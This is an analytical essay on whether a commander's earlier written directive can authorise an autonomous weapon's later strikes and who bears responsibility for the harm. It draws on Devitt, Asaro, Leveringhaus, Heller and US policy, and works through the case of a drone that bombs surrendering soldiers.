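# Whether a Commander's Earlier Decision Can Bind Autonomous Weapons Later, and Who Answers for the Harm

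## The question and the terms it needs

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, finds and attacks targets with no further human decision. When a soldier fires a rifle, the decision to use force and its effect are close together, but an autonomous weapon may attack seconds or weeks after the decision, and nobody may be able to intervene in between. Philosophers, lawyers and military planners disagree about whether the earlier decision can justify what the weapon does later, and about who answers for the harm when something goes wrong.

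One case recurs in much of this debate. A commander releases an armed drone with orders to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. Hours later, the drone finds a column of enemy soldiers trying to surrender and bombs them. In the first well-known version, from Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), the drone bombs them deliberately, for reasons of its own. In Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), it mistakes them for legitimate targets. Himmelreich's version is the better one to use because it assumes much less about the machine's mind and is closer to what existing weapons could do.

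The soldiers in the column are not lawful targets, because they are surrendering. The law of war requires fighters to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones and attack only lawful ones, a rule known as distinction. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) explains that the rule covers surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. Soldiers have already surrendered to drones. According to the trade news site DroneXL (2026), a Russian conscript followed a small quadcopter out of a trench near Kupiansk in June 2023, and a Ukrainian hotline has since arranged more than 4,000 surrenders with drones as guides. A human pilot was watching through that quadcopter's camera, whereas the commander's drone relies on software alone to recognize raised hands as surrender.

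### Devitt's question, and three senses of "bind"

S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, described the problem using two times. At the time of decision, tm, a human fixes what the system may do and releases it. At the time of action, tn, the system acts without further human input. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Devitt looked for a legal precedent for a contract made at tm that validly directs what agents do at tn. The precedent would have to cover contracts whose results may include serious harm, suffering and death, and hold the person who decided at tm responsible for those harms.

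The condition about harm is what makes the question important. People routinely set machines to act later, and harmless cases such as a dishwasher timer don't need a theory of authorisation. The other two conditions raise separate questions, which are easy to confuse because we say that a single order "binds".

An order binds a machine, in the engineer's sense, if the machine will do what the order directs. Testing can show whether it will, at least roughly. An order can also bind as a valid authorisation, which means the earlier decision makes the later act permissible and doesn't merely cause it. Finally, an order can bind the person who gave it, who must then answer for what follows.

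Even the engineer's sense is hard to apply in the surrender case. The order was to attack legitimate targets, and the soldiers were not legitimate targets, so the drone did not do what the commander directed. Yet its software may have run exactly as its programmers wrote it. Himmelreich expects that a commander will have to give such a weapon its orders as a mission description that the machine can parse, which may be much cruder than what the commander meant. The bombing fits that description but not what the commander meant, and the commander had no authority to permit it. Whether the commander answers for it is still open.

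A commander can be responsible for an attack without having validly authorised it. Suppose the commander knows from trials that the drone cannot recognise a white flag, has a report that the unit on the coast road is about to surrender, and sends the drone there anyway. Nothing authorises the bombing that follows, but the commander is still responsible for it, and the lack of a valid authorisation is a large part of what the commander is to blame for.

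Now suppose a careful commander sends a well-tested drone to destroy ammunition trucks in an area that civilians have left. It destroys one. Inside, unknown to any source the commander had or could have had, was a prisoner. On the available evidence the strike was permissible, and the order authorised it. Few people would blame the commander for the prisoner's death, though the family could fairly ask for an explanation. (A philosopher who judges acts by all the facts, including those nobody could know, would call this strike wrong but excusable. The law of war judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them, and on that standard the example holds.)

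The word "valid" can also mislead. A commander may act reasonably in releasing a drone, and it may still be wrong for the drone to drop a particular bomb. Devitt's condition concerns the acts at tn, so showing that the release was sensible does not satisfy it. Much of the disagreement about advance authorisation is over whether permission for the release can extend to each later strike.

The distinction also matters in practice. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use such systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. An officer who can show that the paperwork was in order has such a pretext, unless everyone involved keeps the two questions separate.

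### Which weapons count

Devitt takes the definition of an autonomous weapon from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American policy on the subject. A weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes a weapon that an operator is watching and could override, as long as it does not need the operator's input to attack.

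A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. If the commander had picked out the column on a screen and sent a missile after it, the missile would be semi-autonomous. A drone with orders to look for legitimate targets in a region is autonomous, because it selects this column after tm. The distinction is useful, but the problem of time arises with both kinds of weapon. Soldiers can raise their hands while a missile is in the air, and then the person who selected them has also decided on facts that no longer hold. With an autonomous weapon, the person at tm also never had these particular soldiers in mind.

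The directive does not apply to mines or cyber capabilities. Both act on decisions made earlier, so their exclusion reflects how the Pentagon divides its rules and has no bearing on whether they raise the same moral questions as the weapons the directive covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The American categories depend on what the operator does, so a weapon with quite simple electronics can fall under them.

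The US Department of Defense requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and requires those who authorise a weapon's use to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. It does not require a human to approve each attack, though people often suppose it does, as Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Testing must also give confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, and will otherwise break off or request operator input. So the policy already treats an order given at tm as limited in time and area. Those limits would not have saved the column, which was inside the patrol area during the patrol time.

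That text dates from January 2023 and may not last. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to the think-tank paper CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter that a version with significantly weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline fell in early September. That week, the Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* argued that a better definition would not be enough without human control built into the weapons. Others wanted tighter definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* complained that people use the various labels interchangeably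 and that it is unclear how well the categories handle different kinds of target group.

### Why nobody steps in

A decision made in advance matters most where a human cannot usefully intervene later, and Devitt describes three settings in which that happens.

Some systems, such as weapons that fire at incoming missiles, have to act before a person could take in the situation. In its automatic mode, the Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, searches by radar, tracks a threat and fires. The crew makes its real decision when it puts the gun in that mode. The Department of Defense requires a senior review of most autonomous weapons, but exempts supervised ones that defend crewed ships and bases against missiles and other equipment. Devitt's other example of machine speed is a cyber counter-attack that begins once a threat crosses some threshold.

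Other systems act so slowly that the people overseeing them stop paying attention. A vessel moving through deep water at a few knots can go for long stretches with almost nothing for its overseer to monitor. Devitt's example is the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat from the Australian company Ocius. It crosses the ocean by itself, and a human takes over remotely for tasks such as avoiding a collision. The Bluebottle is not a weapon, but an armed vessel could operate the same way.

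Sometimes there are too many machines for people to supervise each one. Devitt cites the military writer Mick Ryan, who pictures a future task force in which hundreds of people deploy several thousand robots, or about ten per person. A person might have time to judge any one of their strikes, but not all of them at once.

These situations do not support advance decisions equally well. When a missile is seconds away, a commander who has not decided beforehand cannot decide at all. On a slow mission, the machine can often alert someone if the radio link holds, which makes the case for relying on an earlier order much weaker. A commander who cannot supervise a whole swarm could deploy fewer machines. The drone in the surrender case belongs partly to the slow setting and partly to the fast one, since its long patrol ends in a quick strike. If it had a working link when it found the column, we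 would want to know why it did not contact its commander.

### What it takes to be responsible

"Responsible" has several meanings, and the commander may be responsible in one sense but not another. Causal responsibility means only having contributed to an outcome. The soldiers would have lived if the commander had left the drone in its hangar or if the mechanic hadn't fuelled it, so both people are causally responsible for the deaths. Even a storm can be causally responsible for a shipwreck, so causal responsibility does very little to settle who should answer for the harm.

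Moral responsibility is what makes someone a fitting target of praise or blame. Himmelreich describes it as something people acquire through what they have done or brought about, which permits others to react in ways such as judging their character, resenting them or demanding reasons. Himmelreich allows that a commander can be answerable without being blameworthy, owing an explanation and perhaps an apology for harm that was nobody's fault. Responsibility in this sense concerns what has already happened, unlike an officer's duty, on taking charge of a drone, to manage its risks from then on.

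Philosophers usually hold that people are morally responsible only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or were in a position to know, what they were doing. Devitt requires that the decision be the person's own, that the person know the circumstances, and that the person be capable of acting on their intentions. On this account, people are not responsible if they were coerced or could not have foreseen the outcome. Devitt adds that a commander given only partial information, selected to serve somebody's agenda, would not be acting autonomously enough to be morally responsible.

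Devitt notes that in medicine, misleading information undermines the validity of a patient's instructions. Similarly, a commander who was misled about a weapon may neither have authorised its actions nor be responsible for the harm. But commanders should remain responsible when their ignorance is their own fault. For example, an officer who never asked how the drone recognises surrender probably hasn't validly authorised its actions, but should still answer for the harm.

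The time gap makes both conditions, control and knowledge, harder to meet. At tn the commander may be asleep, and neither controls the drone nor knows about the column. If the commander is responsible, it must be because of what the commander could control and foresee at tm. Philosophers call this kind of explanation tracing. The standard example is a drunk driver who cannot steer properly at the moment of the crash. We blame the driver for the crash because of the earlier choice to drink and then drive. It is uncertain how far this example applies to commanders, because the driver did something wrong at the start, while a commander may have taken every care in releasing the drone.

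Legal responsibility, or liability, means being answerable in law, through punishment or compensation. It can exist without moral responsibility, as when a state pays for damage that was nobody's fault, and the reverse is also possible, as when an officer's callous decision breaks no rule. Devitt follows the legal scholar Rain Liivoja and colleagues, for whom a distant device remains under command if an identifiable person directs its activities and is accountable for its behaviour. As a test of who is accountable, this is partly circular, because accountability is one of its conditions. The requirement that somebody directs the device avoids this circularity, but it leaves open the original question of whether an order given hours earlier counts as directing it.

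### Four answers

Devitt cautiously argues that a commander who has prepared carefully enough can set out in writing, in an "advance control directive", what a system may do later, and can be responsible for what it then does. Opponents of advance authorisation hold that a human must make the judgement to kill when force is used, so no earlier decision, however careful, can make the later killing permissible. Sparrow argues that when such a weapon commits an atrocity, there may be no one we can fairly hold responsible, which is known as a responsibility gap. Some who take this problem seriously propose that a person accept the responsibility beforehand. Himmelreich replies that the commander controlled the risk of harm, even if not the particular bombing, and that this is enough to help make the commander responsible for what followed.

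## The case that a written directive can bind machines in advance

Devitt's argument starts from a limit on human thinking. Practice makes some decisions faster. Fighter pilots drill quick and precise responses, and soldiers on exercise learn to stop for the wounded even when it delays the mission. Psychologists call this fast, habitual thinking type 1. But Devitt holds that nobody can speed up type 2 thinking, the slow and reflective kind, and that people are hard to motivate to do it even in normal time. (Devitt takes no side on whether the brain really has two such systems. The argument only needs deliberation to take time.)

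Responsible use of force calls for reflection, but an autonomous weapon may act too fast to allow it, or so rarely that nobody is paying attention when it does. Devitt therefore proposes that people with the authority to decide choose beforehand what the system may do, with experts to consult and no time pressure. This process, which Devitt calls advance control planning, produces an advance control directive that the commander signs. The proposal addresses when to deliberate if a military uses such a weapon, and does not show that it has to use one.

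### Rehearsing at human speed

Most of the planning takes place in simulation, because a simulation can run at whatever speed suits the people watching. Planners slow down a cyber counter-attack that would be over in moments, so they can work through each decision, including the probabilities. They speed up a long undersea surveillance mission, so a person can judge the events without sitting through weeks of empty water. For a swarm, they run the machines at full speed against many different risks and then study the spread of results.

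This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. As Devitt notes, researchers have mostly studied human attention in real time, and their remedies for boredom and overload are better displays or a different division of tasks. Experimenters would have to test whether an officer who has watched a slowed-down battle judges the real one well.

Devitt also relies on the observation that people feel responsible for what they do over long periods, as someone who plants a garden feels responsible for the harvest six months later. But most gardeners return to water and weed, while a commander who has lost contact with a drone can no longer intervene. People can also feel responsible for something without being responsible for it, as parents sometimes do for the actions of a grown-up child.

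Devitt takes eight functions of command from the military historian Martin van Creveld and divides each between people, who plan beforehand, and the machine, which operates afterwards. To assess the situation, for example, the commander works through scenarios in advance with lawyers, simulation experts, decision scientists, engineers and people with operational experience. In the field, the machine compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive. Planners also supply permitted actions and the conditions that trigger them, and the machine selects among these as circumstances change, for instance when a loss of fuel shortens its range. It keeps a record and sends it to the commander once communications resume.

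Some assessing and deciding still happens at tn. The directive reduces it to matching the situation against a list, and in the surrender case the drone fails at this step because it matches the column to the wrong entry.

### What the commander signs

Devitt lists nine things that a directive might contain, leaving the details to each state:

1. a general description of the system, including its speed, range, sensors, communications and weak points
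2. the terrain, weather and other conditions in which people can rely on it
3. the types of mission it may carry out, and their parameters
4. the rules that govern it, including legal obligations
5. the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
6. who is responsible for what, separating functions that the manufacturer designed from behaviour that the commander authorised, and covering any subordinates close enough to watch and intervene
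7. safety procedures
8. what to do with a damaged machine and how to get it back
9. what the machine must record, about itself and its surroundings, for later review

The document should cover what the system will not do as well as what it will. Devitt imagines an autonomous vessel passing a stranded boat full of Australian citizens, which it could help, but doing so might reveal its position. A ship's captain would decide on the spot, but the planners have to decide months ahead. If they don't, the vessel will sail past by default and the commander will answer for the omission.

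The first directive for any weapon would take a lot of work, though later ones could reuse much of it. Some of the tools already exist. Devitt describes a plug-in for a military wargame that corrupts sensor readings and delays messages, so that subordinates in the game carry out orders their commander never intended. The plug-in still needs development, but a commander who had watched that happen a few dozen times would probably write a more cautious directive.

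Devitt sets no legal requirements or operational limits in the chapter and endorses no particular use of autonomous weapons. The chapter's less controversial examples are robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, smart torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and automatic cyber defences. For weapons that choose their own targets, Devitt argues only that if the use of such a weapon is justified in a particular case, it ought to have a directive that sets out the justification and opens it to scrutiny.

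The reverse does not follow, although Devitt writes "iff" ("if and only if"). A directive records a justification that has to come from somewhere else. On the question Devitt began with, a signed directive does well at identifying a person who will answer for the harm, but it does much less to show that the later killing is permissible.

### Who is fit to sign

The signature counts only if the signer meets the conditions of autonomy, knowledge and capability. On autonomy, Devitt draws first on Kant, for whom an autonomous person follows their own rational standards, free of fear and desire, and then on Mill, whose standard is more attainable. Mill holds that people can take advice and still decide for themselves, as long as they weigh it with their own reason. Commanders risk automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine recommends. If an officer signs because the planning software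 marked every scenario green, Devitt would not count the signature as a decision. Devitt calls soldiers in this position "cooked apples". They are sane and well-meaning, but their part in the decision has become so small that they no longer know what is going on or control it, and they may get the blame anyway.

Knowledge here means what Devitt calls advance situational awareness. The commander has to imagine future scenarios in enough detail to be responsible for them if they occur, even when out of contact. The commander must be able to reason about hypothetical cases and probabilities, and must know how the machine works and what makes it halt. Devitt thinks this job requires less physical courage and more patience for long hours of simulation. Senior officers could rely on a good summary of the directive, but Devitt suggests they should still accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

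Bad information can void a directive, as it can a patient's instructions, if it led the signer to a choice they would not otherwise have made. Suppose a manufacturer reports how well its drone recognises surrender but omits that all the trials took place in clear daylight. If a commander signs a directive for a night patrol but would have refused if told, that directive is void. A second commander is equally misled but would have signed anyway, so the second directive remains valid under this test. That is odd, since the second commander is clearly the worse of the two. Some further condition has to exclude the second directive, presumably that no directive can authorise a reckless mission.

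Devitt sometimes sets a higher standard, that commanders must have all the relevant facts about a future deployment. Read literally, this would void every directive, because some of those facts don't exist yet. The standard makes more sense if it requires every relevant fact that anyone could know at tm. That would include the drone's inability to recognise surrender, but not the column's decision to surrender hours later.

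### The law on being "under command"

A related legal debate began with ships and aircraft. Only certain craft may take part in hostilities, and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly as a ship "under the command of an officer" whom the state has commissioned. A similar rule covers military aircraft. The definition goes back to privateers, the private ships that governments once licensed to attack their enemies. Imura explains in *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* that governments did not always control privateers, some of whom abused their rights, and that the Paris Declaration abolished privateering in 1856. The command rule ensures that whoever fights at sea for a state is answerable to it.

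Massingham, McKenzie and Liivoja argue in *Command in the Age of Autonomy* that a remotely controlled craft with nobody aboard can meet this rule without great difficulty, since senior commanders are nearly always far from the units they command. They think the same is arguably true of a craft that follows a program written by people under military discipline, because the program connects the craft to those people and limits what it does. Australia, New Zealand and Denmark already include preprogrammed or automated craft in their definitions of military aircraft. The three lawyers are less sure about systems that learn from their surroundings. They argue that at some level of autonomy nobody is in command any more, and the craft stops being a warship or military aircraft.

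In a later article, *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms*, Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues applied the standard rules for interpreting treaties to the phrase "under the command". They found that militaries understand the phrase in different ways, and that the context and purpose of the treaties do not settle its meaning. So they turned to the drafting history and to what states have done since. These support the view that a commander need not directly oversee every decision, as long as the system is fulfilling the commander's intent. The test Devitt borrows from them requires an identifiable person who directs the device and answers for it, and an adequate connection between the device and a human operator. Devitt tries to supply that connection with a written directive.

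Imura, a legal adviser to Japan's navy, quotes the same article with approval that commanders need not make every decision. But Imura thinks commanders must be aware of the operations conducted under their command, and concludes that vessels with humans "out of the loop" do not qualify as warships. If that is right, a vessel that fights while out of contact is not a warship, however good its directive. Imura still holds commanders responsible at least for the decision to deploy. Cherry (2021) is more optimistic and argues that the existing law of war and responsible state practice already provide enough command and control for lethal autonomous weapons.

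Even on the most generous reading, the rule establishes less than Devitt needs. It determines which craft may fight, but the crew of a warship under faultless command can still commit a war crime. The test of intent also gives a strange result in the surrender case, because the commander never intended an attack on surrendering soldiers. If we apply the test to each act, the drone was under command all morning but ceased to be when it dropped the bomb, which is when we most want to know who was in charge. If we apply it to the whole mission, the drone stays under command, but we can't infer from its status whether anybody authorised that bomb. The second reading is more sensible, since a warship does not lose its status whenever a gunner hits the wrong target.

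### Contract, order or program

Devitt describes the directive as a kind of contract and assumes that trust between humans and AI in military operations can be contractual. The idea comes from research on trust in AI, where trusting a system means believing that it will keep to explicit terms. The practical benefit of putting the terms in writing is that investigators can compare them with what the machine did.

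But a contract needs parties who take on duties, and a drone cannot take on any. If it malfunctions, it has not broken a promise, and a court could not make it pay damages. The University of Queensland's *Holding autonomy to account* takes it as an axiom that machines are not legal entities with responsibilities under the law of war. Devitt's version also places an obligation on the developer, which is more promising because a company can take on duties and a state can sue it. But that would be an ordinary contract between a buyer and a seller. They cannot sign away the protection of the soldiers in the column, who are not party to it, so their agreement cannot be what makes the drone's attack permissible.

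An order to a soldier looks like a better comparison, since it can change what the soldier ought to do. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes the problem as one of justifying the subjection of one person's will to another's. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains it, a legitimate order gives the subordinate a reason to act, whatever its content, and a second reason not to act on certain considerations of their own. A private who is ordered to hold the right bank of a river, but thinks the left is the better position, isn't supposed to weigh that opinion against the order.

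A directive doesn't override every objection. The encyclopedia gives the example of a manager whose instructions displace an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the objection that the task is dangerous or immoral. Soldiers are in a similar position. An American officer, as War on the Rocks observes, does not swear to obey all orders. At the court martial over the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, Lieutenant William Calley testified that his company commander had ordered the killing of everyone there. The commander denied it, and Calley's defence failed.

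Philosophers disagree about how far the duty to refuse extends. The sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria held that a subject who sees that a war is patently unjust must not fight in it, even on the prince's orders. David Estlund disagrees. Philosophers also disagree about where authority comes from. Raz says the normal way to justify authority is to show that people would act better on the reasons they already have if they followed it than if they relied on their own judgment. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that this is the wrong kind of reason. A passing chess champion might make better tactical decisions than a private's sergeant, but that would not give the champion any right to command the private. All these disputes are about subordinates who have reasons and a will. A drone has no judgment of its own for an order to displace. Loading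 a directive into it changes what it will do, as setting a thermostat does, but does not put it under any obligation.

### What the machine lacks, and what it gains

The difference matters because commanders leave a great deal unsaid. Their orders don't always tell a platoon to stop shooting if the enemy comes out with raised hands, because soldiers already know to. Soldiers can also radio back that the situation has changed. Devitt recognises that orders to people leave room for interpretation and that orders to machines will have to spell out many more options. A soldier who kills prisoners can also be blamed, along with the commander.

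Law professor Geoffrey Corn argues in *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016) that soldiers have always been autonomous weapon systems, because they use their own judgement in combat and no training can guarantee how they will use it. The law accepts them because it presumes that training and responsible command will shape that judgement. A commander continues to influence soldiers after basic training, through exercises and the unit's standards, but has no such influence on a truly autonomous weapon and simply unleashes it. Corn compares the weapon to a replacement who goes into combat the same day he arrives from basic training, but says even this comparison is too generous to the weapon, since a recruit starts picking up the unit's standards immediately.

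Corn concludes that the decisive steps in making the weapon lawful must be taken while the state is developing and buying it. One might reasonably object to Devitt that a commander would be reluctant to sign a directive on those terms, because choices engineers made years earlier determine how the drone recognises surrender.

Devitt partly answers this objection by arguing that commanders should take part in design from early on. The sixth entry in the directive also separates what the manufacturer built from what the commander authorised, so investigators know where to look afterwards. But this does not give commanders any more insight into the software, whose judgement, as Corn puts it, they must essentially take on faith.

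Binding a machine in advance also has advantages. Devitt points out that the machine will not be able to withdraw from the agreement or depart from the actions it allows. It will not take revenge for a dead friend. A commander can also ask it to run risks that would be hard to ask of a person. Devitt's example is a small reconnaissance drone whose pictures are worth more than the drone. By the same reasoning, a directive could require an armed drone to hold fire until it is certain, even if the delay gets it shot down.

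A machine can be trusted not to deviate from its instructions only as far as its software is predictable. Devitt concedes that emergent behaviour may escape any contract, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to satisfy the law. A machine that can't deviate won't desert its post as a soldier might, but it also won't refuse to commit a massacre, because it follows bad instructions as well as good ones.

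### Goose Green and the trouble with detailed plans

Soldiers have long distrusted attempts to plan everything in advance. Devitt quotes the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who wrote that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Many armies therefore use mission orders, in which a commander states the aim and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it.

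Devitt's example of the alternative is the battle of Goose Green, in the Falklands War of 1982. Lieutenant-Colonel Herbert Jones, who commanded a British parachute battalion, planned a six-phase attack that specified which company would move through which, and in what order. Special forces had reported a single Argentine company, while brigade intelligence expected three and supporting troops. Jones trusted the special forces' report, which was wrong. The advance stalled in front of trenches with overlapping fields of fire, and Jones died charging a machine-gun post. The British won, and the garrison surrendered the next morning, but Devitt, following the historian Spencer Fitz-Gibbon, says the detailed plan nearly led to disaster.

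The battle shows how a detailed plan depends on the assumptions behind it, though one battle is weak evidence and the bad estimate would have hurt a looser plan as well. The paratroopers could at least abandon phases that no longer made sense, but a drone can do so only if somebody wrote the exception into its directive.

Devitt concludes that autonomous systems, like commanders, need to be agile. This is in tension with the rest of the proposal, because a directive that closely fixes the drone's behaviour will fail when the facts differ from the plan, while letting the drone adapt leaves more of the judgement to software. Mission orders work because the subordinate understands what the commander is trying to achieve, which the drone in the surrender case cannot do.

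Writing more branches helps up to a point. Ten yes-or-no facts that bear on whether to attack produce 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty produce more than a million. Planners can group these and test the important ones, but they can't examine each with the care that Devitt's argument calls for. A default to break off when the situation matches nothing in the directive would deal with many surprises, but only if the machine detects the mismatch. Devitt describes a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence when it is looking at cardboard cut-outs made to fool it. The default would not be triggered in that case, because the software classifies the cut-outs as an ordinary truck.

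### The clause that would have saved the column

Planners should expect surrenders. A directive for the commander's drone should have mentioned them, and the fourth entry, on legal obligations, probably would have. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, lists the principles of the law of war most relevant to these weapons: military necessity, distinction, proportionality, precautions in attack and command responsibility. Including all five in the directive would not have saved the soldiers. The drone had misidentified them as legitimate targets, so it would have attacked them even under an instruction to attack only legitimate targets.

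A useful clause must refer to things the drone can detect. It might require the drone to hold fire and report whenever it detects raised hands, a white flag or weapons on the ground. Suppose trials show that the drone recognises 95 surrenders in 100. The commander who signs the directive knows that the drone will miss about one in twenty, and more in fog or darkness. The clause makes attacks on surrendering people rarer, and the commander may be justified in running the remaining risk, depending on what is at stake. But the commander has no authority to permit an attack on the people the drone misses.

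A cruder clause would work better. If the directive forbids attacks on people in the open and allows strikes only on targets such as radar stations and unoccupied vehicles, the drone only has to recognise people, not whether they are surrendering. That is much easier, though the drone will still sometimes get it wrong. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to go further and ban autonomous weapons that apply force to human targets. Such a restriction would stop this commander's drone from doing much of the job it was sent to do, since most of an enemy force consists of people.

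The commander could instead let the drone search for soldiers but require a person's approval before it attacks them, and forbid the attack if the drone cannot contact anyone. With a person looking at the pictures, the column has a good chance of surviving. But then that person makes the decision to kill at tn, and the directive has authorised only the search.

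## The case that the judgement must be made when force is used

Opponents of advance authorisation want a person to decide before every attack, at the time force is used (tn). Part of their concern is that current software is bad at recognising raised hands, but they also give three other reasons, which often appear mixed together: without that decision, nobody has deliberated about the attack, nobody can change their mind, and nobody has judged the person who dies. All three bear on whether the killing is permissible, and accepting them would not clear the commander of blame.

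### Asaro: a rule is not a decision

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, founded a campaign group for robot arms control in 2009 with Sparrow and two others. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, proposed a treaty under which nobody may take a life without an informed and considered human decision, in every use of force. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing in war is legitimate only if a human has made an informed and considered decision about that use of force.
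2. Making such a decision means applying the law to these people in these circumstances, which takes judgement.
3. Someone who writes a general rule beforehand has not yet applied it to anybody.
4. So an attack that a machine starts on the basis of such a rule is not legitimate.

Asaro supports the second premise with the law on civilians who join in the fighting. An attacker may target them only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets three tests. The civilian's act must be likely to do enough harm, cause that harm directly, and be designed to help one side against the other. A man with a rifle at a roadblock might be a guerrilla, a policeman or somebody defending his family, and only the guerrilla meets the third test. Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, is even harder to apply, because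 an attacker must weigh lives against a military objective with no fixed value for either.

Asaro compares this judgement with the work of a court. Even when a legislature has drafted the law on theft well, judges and juries still have to ask whether it fits each case. Asaro sees the right to due process as essentially the right to have someone ask that question. A commander may pass the duty to judge to a subordinate but not to a machine, because only the subordinate is a responsible person.

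Asaro also requires the decision-maker to be trained, accountable and well informed, and to have time to deliberate. He thinks a badly trained operator who approves targets from a list by pressing a button may be no better than an automaton. Devitt could reasonably reply that if deliberation is what makes a killing legitimate, tm looks like the better time for it. But Asaro requires deliberation about the particular case, and war often makes that impossible because the facts aren't known until tn, when there is too little time to deliberate. Experiments could partly settle whether it is worse to lack the facts or the time.

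Asaro would respond by designing weapons that give people time to decide. If a machine sorts civilians from combatants better than any soldier, it can be used to advise a soldier, who still makes the decision. That would work for a patrol drone with a radio link, but not for a ship's gun with seconds to stop a missile. Asaro allows that negotiators might exempt borderline cases such as missile defences. The exemption is easier to defend because those guns mostly shoot at objects with nobody inside.

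In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) rejects the idea that the machine decides anything, because it treats the weapon as a person. The weapon carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so when it kills, the humans who chose its target categories have decided to kill. Heller also thinks critics exaggerate how much judgement distinction requires. Enemy soldiers in uniform are generally lawful targets even when asleep, and recognising a uniform is a task suited to a camera and a classifier.

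Asaro can accept the first of these points, because the third premise already includes a human decision at tm. The dispute is over whether deciding on kinds of target is enough. The point about uniforms is fair for ordinary combat, but it does not resolve the case of the column, whose soldiers are still in uniform.

Others who want human control also doubt Asaro's version. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) point out that if programmers have confined a weapon to lawful attacks on lawful targets, it is unclear how their decision differs morally from a soldier's. Asaro could reply that the soldier has considered this attack and the programmers have not. But it is not obvious what counts as one attack, or one "use of force". An hour-long artillery barrage might be one use of force, though it kills many people whom the gunners never see. If a day's patrol by a drone is also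 one use of force, the commander has made a considered decision about it and the principle is satisfied. Asaro would presumably count each strike separately, because the machine picks each target. That reading seems right to me, but it means the objection depends on how general the order was, not only on how long ago it was given.

### Leveringhaus: the chance to hold fire

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus agrees with Heller about who makes the decision. In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018), Leveringhaus describes these weapons as executors of targeting decisions that their human programmers made. The objection is to how they execute them:

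1. A soldier who has orders to kill can still decline when the moment comes.
2. This power is morally valuable, because killing a lawful target may be permissible without being desirable.
3. Once an autonomous weapon is out of human hands, it attacks whatever fits its programming, and nobody can decline.
4. So releasing it gives up something valuable, and needs a strong justification.

Leveringhaus (2022) accepts in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* that this conclusion is weaker than Asaro's. On the usual view of the ethics of war, enemy soldiers have no right not to be killed by their opponents, so the machine does not violate their rights by attacking them. If autonomous weapons saved enough lives, that could outweigh the loss of human agency.

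George Orwell described the kind of choice Leveringhaus has in mind. In the Spanish Civil War, Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell was entitled to shoot him but didn't, partly because the trousers made the man look to him like a fellow creature and not a "Fascist". The philosopher Michael Walzer uses the story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, and Shany and Shereshevsky also discuss it.

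The law already forbids attacking soldiers with their hands up, so sparing them does not require mercy. A better example of this argument is the same column an hour earlier, when its soldiers were trudging away from the front with their rifles slung and had not yet thought of surrendering. They were lawful targets, but a human pilot might have let them go.

Shany and Shereshevsky add that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. Human forces use that permission selectively. Machines that always used it in full could make war much deadlier without breaking the law. This is a good point, but a commander can partly address it with a directive that allows less than the law does, for instance by forbidding attacks on retreating soldiers. Such a directive covers only the kinds of restraint that somebody foresaw. The two lawyers concede that their case would be weaker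 if machines could hold back as people do, but they see few signs that states plan to build such machines.

They also value choice for its own sake, even if a soldier spares someone on a whim. They think people on both sides need to believe that the outcome isn't fixed, and that this belief is part of a dignified life. I find this less convincing. Suppose an engineer adds a random number generator to the drone, so that it spares one target in ten. The outcome is no longer fixed and every soldier below has some reason to hope, but nobody's dignity seems any better protected. We admire Orwell for noticing something about the man and responding to it. The argument is stronger if it relies on that ability to respond, which neither a fixed program nor a random one has.

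### Soldiers as they are

Heller's main complaint is that critics compare the machine with a soldier who doesn't exist, one who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger out of the decision. Psychologists have found over decades that people do none of this reliably, and combat makes them worse at all of it. In a firefight, most soldiers want to survive and have little time to contemplate the value of a life. Distance from danger doesn't guarantee reflection either. One drone pilot told the writer Peter Singer that the work was "like a video game" and could get "a little bloodthirsty".

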